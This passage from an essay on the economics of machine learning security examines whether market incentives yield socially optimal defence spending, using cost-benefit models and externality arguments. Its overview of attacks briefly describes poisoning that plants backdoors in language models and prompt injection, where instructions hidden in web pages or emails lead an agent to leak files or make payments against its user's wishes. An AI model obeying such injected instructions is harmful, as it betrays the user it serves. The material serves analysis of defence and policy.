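# Do Market Incentives Alone Produce the Right Level of Security in Machine Learning Systems?

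## What would the right amount of security be?

Machine learning systems are programs that developers build by fitting a model to examples, instead of writing every rule by hand. Hospitals, banks and carmakers use them, and the newer language models behind chatbots write text and code and can act on a user's behalf. All of them are open to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately manipulates a system's inputs or training data, or sends it queries, to make it misbehave or leak information. Defences exist, but they cost money and usually reduce accuracy or speed. The decision about how much defence to buy falls mostly to firms, either the developer, which trains a model and supplies it to others, or the deployer, which uses the model in its own product or operations.

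Researchers disagree over whether firms will choose the right level of security without government intervention. Borrellas and Unceta (2021), in *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications*, concluded that existing incentives suffice and that governments need no new policy. The older literature on computer security is more pessimistic. Ross Anderson, in the chapter *Economics* of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), attributes many failures to wrong incentives, where the people who guard a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. Judging between these views requires a definition of the right level of security, which economists usually set by weighing the harm from attacks against the cost of preventing it.

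### The attacks and what they damage

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by what they damage. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes its outputs wrong, and an attack on privacy leaks data or details of the model. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, where someone gets around the limits a developer has set.

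In the textbook case, an attacker alters the system's input. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a road-sign classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". The attack worked on every laboratory image and on 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. These figures are attack success rates, the share of attempts that achieve their aim in a given test, and they depend heavily on the test. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves and had full access to it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Certain functions of certain products failed every time, but the attacks did not carry over from one product to another, and the overall success rate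 was much lower than the earlier work had suggested.

Attackers can also tamper with training data, which is known as poisoning. Borrellas and Unceta cite an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues in which corrupting 8 per cent of a medical dataset changed the recommended drug dose by 75 per cent for half the patients. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes 2025 work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. As few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of very different sizes, so size gives less protection than one might hope. Poisoning mostly damages integrity, but it can also make a model useless, and the damage can spread to firms that unknowingly build on the poisoned model.

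Extraction attacks damage privacy. Some recover pieces of the training data or show whether a particular person's record was in it, and others copy the model. Leaked medical records hurt the patients, while a copied model hurts the developer that paid to train it.

Language models brought two further problems. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, so the attacker is the user and the victim, if there is one, is usually somebody else. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues note that this often harms the user, through leaked files, false summaries or a recommendation for a fraudulent product. The stakes are higher when the system is an agent that can send mail or make payments on its own. According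 to the OECD post, Santander and Mastercard announced in March 2026 what they described as Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework.

### What defence buys, and what it costs

Robustness, as used here, is how well a model keeps behaving as intended under attack. (NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines it more broadly, as holding up under any variety of circumstances.) Security is the protection of the whole system, including access controls, permissions, monitoring and the model's own robustness. A firm can therefore greatly improve security without making its model any more robust. For example, an email assistant that follows a hidden instruction does little harm if it has no permission to send anything. Vassilev and colleagues observe that no current defence stops every prompt injection, and they suggest that designers plan for some to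 succeed, for instance by splitting work between models with different permissions. Something similar may explain the traffic-sign results. Commercial systems commonly store a sign's location once they have detected it, which *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* names as one likely reason the attacks did poorly, so the underlying classifier may be as easy to fool as ever.

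The bill for all this comes in several currencies:

- **Computing.** One standard defence trains the model on attacked examples as well as ordinary ones. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may become prohibitively expensive for models that handle several kinds of input at once.
- **Accuracy.** A model tuned to resist attack may do worse on ordinary inputs, and in most cases there is no mathematically best compromise between the two.
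- **Wrongly refused requests.** A filter strict enough to stop most jailbreaks will turn away some honest users too.
- **Staff time.** Whoever proposes a defence ought to try hard to break it, which is slow work that teams often skimp on.
- **Delay.** Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, recalls that Microsoft invested heavily in security only once Windows dominated its market, and then delivered the next version, Vista, late and over budget.

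At the far end lies formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It costs so much that in aviation and cryptography its main uses are the ones that regulations require. One could take that as a sign that buyers will not pay for strong assurance unless someone forces them to, or simply as a sign that for most products it is not worth the price. The bare fact fits both readings. (Measured costs for machine learning come later.)

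### Why the best level of risk is not zero

Defence costs money, so there must be a point beyond which more of it is a waste. Economists find that point by comparing marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of defence, with marginal benefit, which is the expected loss that unit prevents. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, turn this into a question a manager could ask: would spending another $1 million cut our expected losses by more than $1 million?

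Their worked example concerns an imaginary maker of household appliances. A breach of one of its databases would cost the company $20 million and has a 20 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $4 million. On the curve they assume for this case, the first million spent on defence halves the chance of a breach, which saves $2 million. A second million would reduce the expected loss from $2 million to about $1.33 million, saving only $0.67 million. The company should therefore stop after the first million and accept a 10 per cent chance of a breach.

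In their model, spending can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero but never eliminate it. Risk may be even harder to eliminate in machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. A firm that insisted on zero risk would have to withdraw the product and lose whatever good it does. Moore credits this line of modelling with showing that unlimited security budgets would be undesirable even if they were feasible.

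### The firm's sum and society's sum

The same reasoning fits in a few lines of algebra. Let z be what a firm spends on defence, with lost accuracy and delay counted at their money value. Let p(z) be the chance of a successful attack, and L the firm's own loss if one succeeds. Suppose that p falls as z rises, but by less with each further dollar. The firm wants the smallest total of spending and expected loss, so it chooses z to minimise

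z + p(z)L.

At the minimum, a small change in z makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero: 1 + p'(z)L = 0. Rearranged, this is

−p'(z)L = 1.

Here p'(z) is the change in the chance of an attack for each extra dollar spent, a negative number. The left side is therefore the expected loss that the last dollar saves the firm. The private optimum is the level of spending at which that saving equals one dollar.

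An attack may also hurt people outside the firm. Call their loss E. Society as a whole does best when z minimises

z + p(z)(L + E),

and the same step gives

−p'(z)(L + E) = 1.

This is the social optimum, where the last dollar spent on defence reduces the total expected loss to everyone, including the firm, by one dollar. If E is positive, −p'(z) equals 1/(L + E) at the social optimum, which is smaller than its value of 1/L at the firm's optimum. Since −p'(z) shrinks as spending grows, the social optimum is at a higher z. The gap comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. It involves no stupidity or malice, and the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls the likely outcome "rational underinvestment".

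In the appliance maker example, p(z) = 0.2/(1 + z), with z in millions of dollars, and L is $20 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach would also cost outsiders $60 million. The firm's condition is 4/(1 + z)² = 1, so it spends $1 million. Society's condition is 16/(1 + z)² = 1, so the right amount for society is $3 million.

| Spending on defence | Chance of a successful attack | Spending plus the firm's expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Total |
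|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m (private optimum) | 10% | $3m | $6m | $9m |
| $3m (social optimum) | 5% | $4m | $3m | $7m |
| $7m | 2.5% | $7.5m | $1.5m | $9m |

Spending $7 million is exactly as wasteful as spending $1 million, so demanding as much security as possible could waste as much as underinvestment does. The table also shows a market failure, which economists define as a case where a change could leave some people better off and nobody worse off, but voluntary dealings do not bring it about. Going from $1 million to $3 million costs the firm a net $1 million and saves outsiders $3 million. If the outsiders paid the firm $2 million to do it, both sides would come out $1 million ahead. But the outsiders may be thousands of strangers who don't know they are at risk, in which case nobody makes the offer.

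The private and social answers coincide if E is zero or if the firm has to pay E. E is close to zero for a warehouse whose sorting model misroutes only its own stock. If the firm has to pay E, its costs are z + p(z)L + p(z)E, which is also society's sum, so the firm chooses the level of security that is best for society. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the same result for accident law, where an injurer who must always pay for the harm minimises the cost of care plus expected harm, as society would want. He adds that customers can have the same effect without a court. If they know a product's risks perfectly, they will pay less for a riskier one, so the seller bears the harm through a lower price. Both mechanisms can fall short, because some injurers escape suit or lack the money to pay, and some customers misjudge the risk.

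Some of what the algebra leaves out could lead a firm to buy more defence than is good for everyone. The algebra assigns all of z to the firm, but honest users bear part of it when a filter wrongly refuses them. And when someone copies a model, part of the developer's loss may be a gain to people who then get a cheaper substitute. The algebra also treats attackers as a fixed hazard, although real attackers respond to what defenders do.

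### Three questions, and two meanings of "market alone"

Arguments about the market for security often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The two conditions above cover only whether firms spend enough on their own systems, assuming each dollar goes where it does the most good.

A firm could budget the right amount for security and still spend it on the wrong things, such as retraining a model when cutting the model's permissions would have done more. Moore reports that security chiefs tend to work from structured lists of recommended controls, without estimating probabilities and losses. Such lists may contain good advice, but following one doesn't tell a firm how much loss another million in spending would prevent.

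Defensive research produces new methods of protecting models or measuring their protection, rather than applying known ones. A new method lowers p(z) at every level of spending for every firm that learns of it. Anderson uses published science as his example of a positive externality, because everyone can benefit and the researcher captures only part of the gain. So even if every firm defended its own systems to the right degree with the methods available, there could still be too little research into new ones.

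"Market alone" is also ambiguous. In the narrow sense it means prices, contracts and reputation, with no court to award damages to injured strangers. The wider sense adds ordinary courts and tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, and excludes only new regulation, taxes and subsidies. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian because someone tampered with a stop sign. She never bought the car, so she had no chance to pay less for a riskier one. If she has no right to damages, her injury stays in E, except for whatever the bad publicity costs the carmaker. A right to damages shifts the cost to the carmaker, provided she can prove her case and the company can pay. Whether the market is enough may well depend on which sense is meant. Borrellas and Unceta rely on both customers who refuse unsafe products and the deterrent effect of tort damages, so their argument for doing without new policy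 concerns the market in the wider sense.

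## Why might the market get there on its own?

Borrellas and Unceta argue for relying on the market in a few paragraphs of *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications*. They ask whether unrestricted use of machine learning gives the greatest total welfare, meaning benefits minus costs for everyone, even though models can be hard to interpret, unfair, easy to attack or prone to leak private data. They want legislators to adapt the law to deal with opaque and unfair models, but they see no need for new intervention to deal with attacks and leaks.

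### The argument in six steps

Their section on attacks, which they call "Safety", runs roughly like this:

1. An attack can hurt users and bystanders, so consumers refuse products that they think too easy to attack, and voters object when public bodies use them.
2. If an attack does cause damage, tort law makes the firm compensate the victims, and the prospect of paying deters it from launching a weak product.
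3. A firm that wants to sell must therefore invest in defence, at least up to the level that customers and the public will accept.
4. Nobody can remove all risk, so investment continues for as long as a further unit of security brings more benefit than it costs.
5. The same test applies to research on new defences. Companies stand to gain the most from these, so private funds will pay for the research even more than public funds do.
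6. Existing incentives therefore already make models as secure as they should be, and governments need no new policy.

On this view, no carmaker would systematically launch self-driving cars, and no technology company would launch voice assistants, without the robustness that buyers tacitly require. The car is the better example because its buyer rides in it and would be hurt in a crash, and because crashes make news and lead to lawsuits. A carmaker that can't secure its car may also delay its launch, which protects pedestrians as well as customers.

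A more recent model supports that part of the argument. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, considers a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. Let α be the breadth of deployment, d the security spending, θ the capability of the AI, μ the organisation's readiness to use it and λ the severity of a breach. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d.

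The first two terms are the gain from using AI, less the cost of reorganising work around it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is the damage a breach would do. Damage grows with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access before they have learned to contain them. If breaches are costly enough for the firm to buy any security at all (λθ > 1), the most profitable breadth of deployment works out at

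α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

With μ = 4 and λ = 4, a firm whose AI has a capability of 1 chooses α = 2, compared with 5 if breaches were impossible. If the capability rises to 2.25, the firm cuts α to 1.25. It holds back the better technology to protect itself, without a regulator requiring it. But the firm considers only its own losses, and Choi notes that breaches can also harm other people. If including their losses raised λ from 4 to 6.25, the best choice for everyone at a capability of 1 would be α = 1, half of what the firm chooses.

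The market argument also allows for differences between products, so an undefended model is not by itself evidence that the market has failed. Borrellas and Unceta accept that some models will stay poorly defended, but only where the people affected don't care enough to sue or boycott. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) gives managers similar advice from the technical side, arguing that the need for robust models varies between companies and that tackling the problem immediately would probably be counterproductive for most.

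### What the conclusion needs

A firm acting in its own interest will choose the level of security that is best for society only if the losses from attacks fall on the firm or its customers. Customers must also be able to judge how secure a product is and switch to a competitor. Courts must make sure that anyone else who is harmed is compensated. Whoever funds research must capture enough of the gain to justify the expense. Most of these conditions are missing from the six steps, though other parts of the same paper discuss some of them.

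Borrellas and Unceta write throughout about threats as users perceive them. Buyers who wrongly think a product is secure put no pressure on its maker, and buyers who panic over a rare attack push for too much defence. Borrellas and Unceta address this problem in one case, a dishonest company that trains models for clients and secretly captures their data. Clients can't tell it from an honest one even after using it. They expect honest suppliers to get certificates from independent third parties, and large firms such as Amazon to behave well to protect their reputations. Certification might also work for robustness, provided that the certifier can measure it. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, expects businesses and governments to be more cautious customers than households, and warns of information gaps in consumer markets. The argument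 probably fits a bank choosing a fraud-detection model better than a family choosing a smart speaker.

Borrellas and Unceta concede that when a firm has abnormal market power, its customers lose the influence that switching gives them, and the result may be worse for society. They are discussing explanations of a model's decisions, but the reasoning applies equally to security.

Their treatment of the courts is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Elsewhere they point out that victims may be unable to prove that an opaque, constantly retrained model caused their injury, which leads to fewer claims and more damage than is ideal. They propose changing liability rules for that reason, yet their argument about attacks relies on existing tort law. They also observe that vulnerability to attack usually doesn't come from developer negligence, but their default rule makes firms pay only when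 they are at fault. Such a rule can still produce the right amount of care, but only if judges know how much robustness to require, and the authors don't explain how judges would learn this.

### The strongest incentive may still be too weak

The fifth step of the argument is that companies have "the strongest incentives to fix the security threats" because they are likely to gain the most financially. The sixth is that current incentives are therefore appropriate. Even if most of the argument's premises are true, this conclusion doesn't follow, because a company's incentive can be stronger than anyone else's and still be too weak.

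The appliance maker from the previous section has $20 million of its own at stake and $60 million of other people's. If that $60 million is spread evenly across 60,000 people, each stands to lose $1,000, and the company has by far the largest stake of any single party. It still spends $1 million on defence, when $3 million would be best for everyone taken together.

Borrellas and Unceta's marginal rule puts the optimum where the cost of more security exceeds "the benefit it would bring", but they don't say who benefits. If they mean the benefit to everyone, the rule describes the social optimum, but a firm has no reason to follow it unless it bears other people's losses. If they mean the benefit to the firm, firms will follow the rule, but it leads to the private optimum. The argument depends on both readings, which give the same optimum only if the premises about losses, customers and courts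 hold.

The claim also becomes stronger during the argument, going from firms meeting the minimum requirements for commercial success and social acceptance to models that are "optimally safe in the shortest amount of time". A product can be secure enough to sell without being as secure as it should be. The shortest time is also not necessarily the best, since speeding up research costs money, and by the paper's own marginal rule a slower programme will sometimes be worth more.

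The paper is more careful in its section on privacy, where it argues that the market gives the right result "in the absence of negative externalities". The section on attacks omits this condition, although it mentions harm to third parties. The paper closes by asking researchers to give special attention to externalities and monopoly. As a whole, it supports the conditional claim that markets provide enough security where attacks do little harm to outsiders and customers have real alternatives. Anyone who makes a stronger claim has to explain why markets could still provide enough security when attacks do harm outsiders.

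### Why an externality does not prove a market failure

The fullest attempt at such an explanation concerns ordinary computer security. In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the economist Dourado (2012) calls it a "colossal error" to see an externality and immediately infer a market failure. Analysts have to infer the failure because nobody can observe a beneficial trade that doesn't take place, and Dourado thinks most writers on cybersecurity skip the work this requires.

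The argument starts from a result about bargaining in *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). Coase argued that restraining the party that does the damage is also harmful, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In his main example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton.

| Steers in the herd | Crops lost per year | Added by the last steer |
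|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose a third steer would earn the cattle-raiser $2 a year after his other costs. If the law makes him pay for damage, he won't keep it, because he would owe $3 in compensation. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer. He gains by accepting anything over $2, so he gives it up in this case too. If the steer earned him $4, he would keep it under either rule. The law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd. The same reasoning applies to a fence that costs $9 a year. With four steers and no cheaper remedy, the fence is worth building, and whichever of the two would gain from it will pay for it.

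Economists call this the Coase theorem, a name George Stigler gave it later. In Dourado's version, markets handle externalities efficiently when property rights are clear enough and the costs of making a deal are low enough. Coase described costless bargaining as "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it, and the costs of doing all this prevent many deals that would otherwise be worth making.

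Still, people sometimes make deals where theorists had assumed there were none. For twenty years, economists cited beekeeping as a textbook market failure because they assumed that nobody paid for the pollination bees provide or the nectar they collect. Then Steven Cheung asked beekeepers and farmers, and found that farmers routinely paid for pollination, at rates that varied with the crop and the season.

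When bargaining is impractical, a firm can sometimes profit by providing what the people affected would have bargained for. Dourado gives the example of a lighthouse, which can't easily charge passing ships. A harbour that collects docking fees has a reason to build one because it earns money from each ship that arrives safely. Similarly, smokers and non-smokers in a bar are unlikely to negotiate over each cigarette, but the owner earns most by choosing the smoking rule that customers as a group value most. Dourado extends this reasoning to internet providers, which serve both the owners of infected computers and the customers whom those computers slow down. If a provider leaves infected machines connected, he argues, its customers probably prefer that to paying for the extra support calls that disconnecting them would cause. This assumes that customers know infected machines are slowing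 their service.

Customs among firms can also improve security. Security staff at different internet providers know one another, ask each other to deal with abuse, and can blacklist a provider that ignores them. Dourado regards this as an informal legal system that is cheaper and more flexible than courts. He worries that making providers liable for the damage would set firms that now cooperate against each other.

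### Large externalities that change nothing

Dourado argues that some externalities, which he calls inframarginal, may be enormous in total but don't affect the decision someone is actually facing. In his example, society benefits when everyone can read and do arithmetic, pupils learn both by sixth grade, and nobody leaves school before ninth. Subsidizing tenth grade would then add nothing to that benefit, however large it is. Similarly, a power company or a bank would lose so much in a serious attack that it may already have taken every precaution that is worthwhile for society as a whole.

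This can happen, but the model in the previous section shows that it requires special circumstances. At the private optimum −p'(z) equals 1/L, so one more dollar of defence saves outsiders −p'(z)E, which is E/L. For the appliance maker that comes to $3. The external benefit at the margin is small only if outsiders stand to lose little compared with the firm, or if useful defences come in lumps. Suppose that the only effective measure costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a breach from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The company buys it because it reduces the company's expected losses by $3.8 million. Outsiders' expected losses fall by $11.4 million at no cost to them, and further spending would not help them because no other measure works.

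Dourado suspects that much of computer security is like this. If firms that run critical infrastructure do too little, he thinks the most likely reason is that they don't know which further precautions are worth their cost, and regulators may not know either. Some of machine learning fits this description. For example, no current defence stops prompt injection completely. But if ignorance is what holds security back, someone needs enough reason to pay for finding out what works, and the examples of the harbour and the bar don't show whether anyone has one.

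Dourado's direct evidence is thin. He cites a 2004 survey in which 63 per cent of financial firms had raised their security budgets over the previous year, and an estimate from 2000 that firms earned less on their last dollar of security than on other technology spending. Rising budgets show that firms care about security, but the budgets could still be too low. The return to the firm also does not include what outsiders gained. Dourado acknowledges the limits and claims only that the evidence for a failure in unregulated infrastructure is weak. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to intervene.

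Some people who believe the failures are real support him on that last point. In *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) describe cases where the harm clearly reached outsiders. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, disrupted life for people who had never been its customers. In 2016 teenagers used hundreds of thousands of hijacked webcams and similar devices to knock out large parts of the North American internet. Yet Healey and colleagues also call the research on such failures thin and mostly anecdotal, and they want regulators to show evidence of a failure before making rules. With so little evidence available, the decision to regulate depends largely on which side has to provide it, so people who share Dourado's presumption will leave the market alone on the same facts that lead people with the opposite presumption to regulate.

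### Developers, deployers and strangers

Most of these ideas come from farms, harbours and internet providers, and some apply to machine learning better than others. They seem most promising between a developer and the firms that deploy its model, because the parties are few, know one another, and already have contracts in which they could settle who defends against what.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models such a relationship, with one developer and several competing deployers. Safety here means anything that more training data can improve, including resistance to attack. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each deployer separately. The deployers can add their own training before they compete for customers. They invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer product lets each one take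 business from its rivals. But the developer may invest too little, because its work benefits every deployer and the fees give it only part of the gain.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose that deployers pay a flat subscription, that the developer gets half the gain from each bargain, and that n of its training examples are worth only √n of a deployer's own. As long as the deployers still add some training themselves, the developer then invests a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but in this model such compensation "does not naturally occur". That is discouraging for anyone who relies on Coasean bargaining to fix the problem, since these parties already bargain with each other. But the result follows from assuming that each deployer bargains alone, after the developer has invested, and deployers that pooled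 their money beforehand might do better. Tsoy's main measures also leave out direct harm to consumers, so the best outcome for the industry could still fall short of the best outcome for society.

A developer that also sells finished products is a fairly close counterpart to the harbour. It collects the gains from a more robust model directly, with no fee to negotiate. A developer that serves many customers from one shared model is somewhat like the bar owner. If one customer's poisoned data makes the model worse for the rest, the developer risks losing all of them, so it has good reason to keep the data clean. Informal norms may also develop among developers, who are few and deal with each other repeatedly. But norms like those among internet providers depend on the injured party's ability to retaliate, and they protect outsiders only by accident.

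None of this helps a pedestrian who is hit by a car after someone tampers with a stop sign. She can't know in advance which carmaker or developer to bargain with. She and the driver aren't customers of the same business, so nobody is in the bar owner's position of weighing her interests against his. She could join with everyone else who uses the roads, but Coase thought that government regulation was particularly likely to improve matters when large numbers of people are involved, as with factory smoke. He added that regulation has its own costs and that doing nothing is often better. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which concerns job losses, argues that firms can't make a binding agreement about an internal choice the other side can't observe. That difficulty seems to apply here too, because outsiders largely can't observe how thoroughly a company has hardened its model.

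Part of Coase's reasoning still applies among strangers. Because harm is reciprocal, the firm whose model failed may not be the party that could have prevented the damage most cheaply. Dourado describes a Georgian newspaper that attackers flooded with traffic during the Russian invasion of 2008. The newspaper moved to Google's blogging service, which was probably far cheaper than cleaning up the computers sending the traffic. With AI agents, the cheapest precaution might be for a bank to hold unusual payments for a day, rather than for the developer to prevent the failure. A rule that charged every loss to developers could miss such precautions.

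AI may eventually make bargaining between strangers easier. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines personal AI agents that negotiate constantly on people's behalf, so that a delivery lorry would pay a fee to enter the street of a child with asthma, and ten thousand residents could form a coalition instantly. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, and he accepts that Coase's result is a benchmark and not a description of reality. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also expects such agents to reduce the costs of making deals dramatically. Easier bargaining would not be enough for security, though, because the pedestrian's agent would need to know how easily each approaching car could be fooled before it could name a price, and the agent would itself be a target for prompt injection. At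 present, she can only bring a claim against the carmaker in court after the accident.

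## How much defence does a firm buy when it counts only its own losses?

If the pedestrian never brings that claim, the carmaker weighs the cost of defence against only its own losses. It may still spend a lot on defence. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is the usual starting point for working out how much. It models a firm deciding what to spend on protecting information such as a customer list.

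### The 37 per cent rule

In the model, v is the probability that an attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing more on security, and L is the firm's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed because a firm usually has more influence over its own weaknesses than over its attackers. With no further spending, the firm expects to lose vL. Spending z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to p(z), which they call the security breach probability function. They assume that a system that starts with no weakness stays safe without further spending. For any other system, as described earlier, each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and no budget removes it entirely. The firm spends up to its private optimum.

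To get from there to an amount of money, Gordon and Loeb need a definite shape for p(z). They use two families of curves:

p(z) = v/(1 + az)^b and p(z) = v^(1 + az).

Here a and b (with b at least 1) measure how much protection a dollar buys. In the first family with b = 1, the best amount to spend is

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a,

or nothing if avL is 1 or less. Dividing by vL turns this into a share of the expected loss, (√x − 1)/x, where x stands for avL. The share is largest at x = 4, where it is exactly a quarter. The appliance maker from *Investing in Cybersecurity*, which spent $1 million against an expected loss of $4 million, sits right at this maximum. In the second family the share is (ln y)/y, where y = −avL ln v, and it peaks at 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Gordon and Loeb prove that no curve in either family calls for more than that. Roughly speaking, if defence works badly then little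 of it is worth buying, and if it works well then a little is enough.

The 37 per cent is a maximum share of the expected loss, not a target, so a firm with a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 million should spend at most about $370,000. The limit covers only new spending. As *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains, the vulnerability v already reflects the firm's existing protection, so the rule can't be used to judge a company's whole security budget.

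In the second family of curves, protecting a very vulnerable system is extremely expensive, which is less well known than the model's main result but may matter more for machine learning. With a = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the firm spends nothing if v is below about 0.1, because the system is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because the money would achieve too little. An image classifier that a skilled attacker can fool almost every time could be in the upper range, and a firm that spends nothing on defending it isn't necessarily careless.

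The ceiling depends on the shape of the curve. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, report that later authors proved it for every curve that is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before. They also cite work by Hausken on curves where the first dollars achieve little and later ones more, and the ceiling does not hold for those. It also fails for all-or-nothing defences. The one described earlier, which saves the appliance maker $3.8 million, would still be worth buying at $3.5 million, or 87.5 per cent of the company's expected loss. Many defences for machine learning are all-or-nothing, such as retraining a model.

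Gordon and Loeb also leave out catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, and they admit there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities. The rule is therefore least reliable for the attacks that governments worry about most.

### Adding other people's losses

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extended the model to include losses that fall on outsiders. The same ceiling applies, so the best level of security spending for society is at most 37 per cent of the combined expected losses of the firm and outsiders. How far the firm's spending falls short of that level depends on its share of the losses.

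This example uses the simplest curve, p(z) = v/(1 + az), with v = 0.5 and a = 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 halves the risk. It assumes that an attack is certain and that a successful one costs the firm $2 million and outsiders $6 million. If the firm counts only its own loss, avL = 10 and it spends (√10 − 1)/0.00001, or about $216,000. Counting all $8 million would raise avL to 40 and spending to about $532,000. The table keeps the total loss at $8 million and varies the firm's share. The last column shows how much the firm's choice reduces total costs (spending plus everyone's expected loss), as a percentage of the largest possible reduction.

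| Firm's own loss | Outsiders' loss | Firm spends | Chance of a successful attack | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8m | none | $532,000 | 7.9% | 100% |
| $2m | $6m | $216,000 | 15.8% | 89% |
| $0.5m | $7.5m | $58,000 | 31.6% | 50% |
| $0.2m | $7.8m | nothing | 50% | 0% |

In the second row, the market does better than one might expect. The firm spends only about two-fifths of what it should, yet it achieves 89 per cent of the possible saving, because the first dollars spent reduce losses the most. Outsiders' expected loss falls from $3 million to about $950,000, even though the firm counts only its own losses. Spending another $316,000 would still be worthwhile, since it would reduce total expected losses by $632,000.

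The market does much worse further down the table. On this curve, a firm spends nothing until its own loss passes $200,000, however much others stand to lose. Above that point, the chance of a successful attack at the firm's chosen level of spending is √(v/(aL)). A firm that bears a quarter of the loss therefore leaves the risk twice as high as it should be, and one that bears a sixteenth leaves it four times as high. The model does not determine who bears the losses, which is the subject of the next section.

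The analysis so far takes the product as given, but in Choi's model the firm also decides how widely to deploy its AI, so a large security budget can be a sign that it has deployed too much. For each unit of AI deployed, the firm spends √(λθ) − 1 on defence, where λ is the severity of a breach and θ is the capability of the system. In the earlier example, with λ = 4 and θ = 1, it deploys 2 units and spends 2 on defence. If it also counted other people's losses, raising λ to 6.25, it would deploy 1 unit and spend 1.5. Its total budget would be smaller, but it would spend 50% more on defending each unit.

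### When attackers respond

Ebel and Mitra add an attacker with costs and choices of its own, and give the firm the first move. The attacker sees how vulnerable the system is and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a breach is worth G to the attacker, who therefore chooses the number of attempts y that maximises

G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy.

If s is no higher than 1 − e^(−c/G), attacking doesn't pay, so the attacker stays away. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings s down to this level the price of deterrence.

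In their illustration, a breach costs the firm 10 and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.75/(1 + z), where z is the firm's spending on defence. Under Gordon and Loeb's formula, the firm should spend 1.74. But until spending reaches about 2.15, better defence leads the attacker to make more attempts, so moderate spending reduces losses by less than the formula predicts. Spending plus expected loss is about 9.3 with no defence and 8.6 when the firm spends 1.74. The firm does best by spending about 6.9, nearly four times the formula's figure, which deters the attacker entirely. This also fully protects outsiders, even though the firm counts only its own losses.

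The same model can also produce the opposite result if the firm's own loss is halved to 5 while the attacker's gain stays at 10. Going undefended then costs the firm about 4.6, which is less than the price of deterrence, and smaller amounts of defence cost more than they save, so the firm buys none. If outsiders bear the other 5, full deterrence is still the best choice for society, but the firm provides no protection even though it bears half the loss. Deterrence also depends on attempts being expensive. If each attempt cost 0.1 instead of 1, the price of deterrence would rise to about 74, far more than anyone stands to lose. Attackers who can automate their attempts against a machine learning model probably face costs closer to the lower figure. The economic model also includes only one firm, whereas a real attacker who gives up on one target may turn to another.

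### Choosing between an ordinary model and a robust one

A firm using machine learning often faces a choice between two models, with no sliding scale of spending. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris, sets out this choice for attacks on a model's inputs. Their symbols, two of which now change meaning, are as follows:

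- **A** is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- **z** is the accuracy lost by making the model robust, so the robust model's accuracy is A − z.
- **p** is the share of inputs that attackers have altered.
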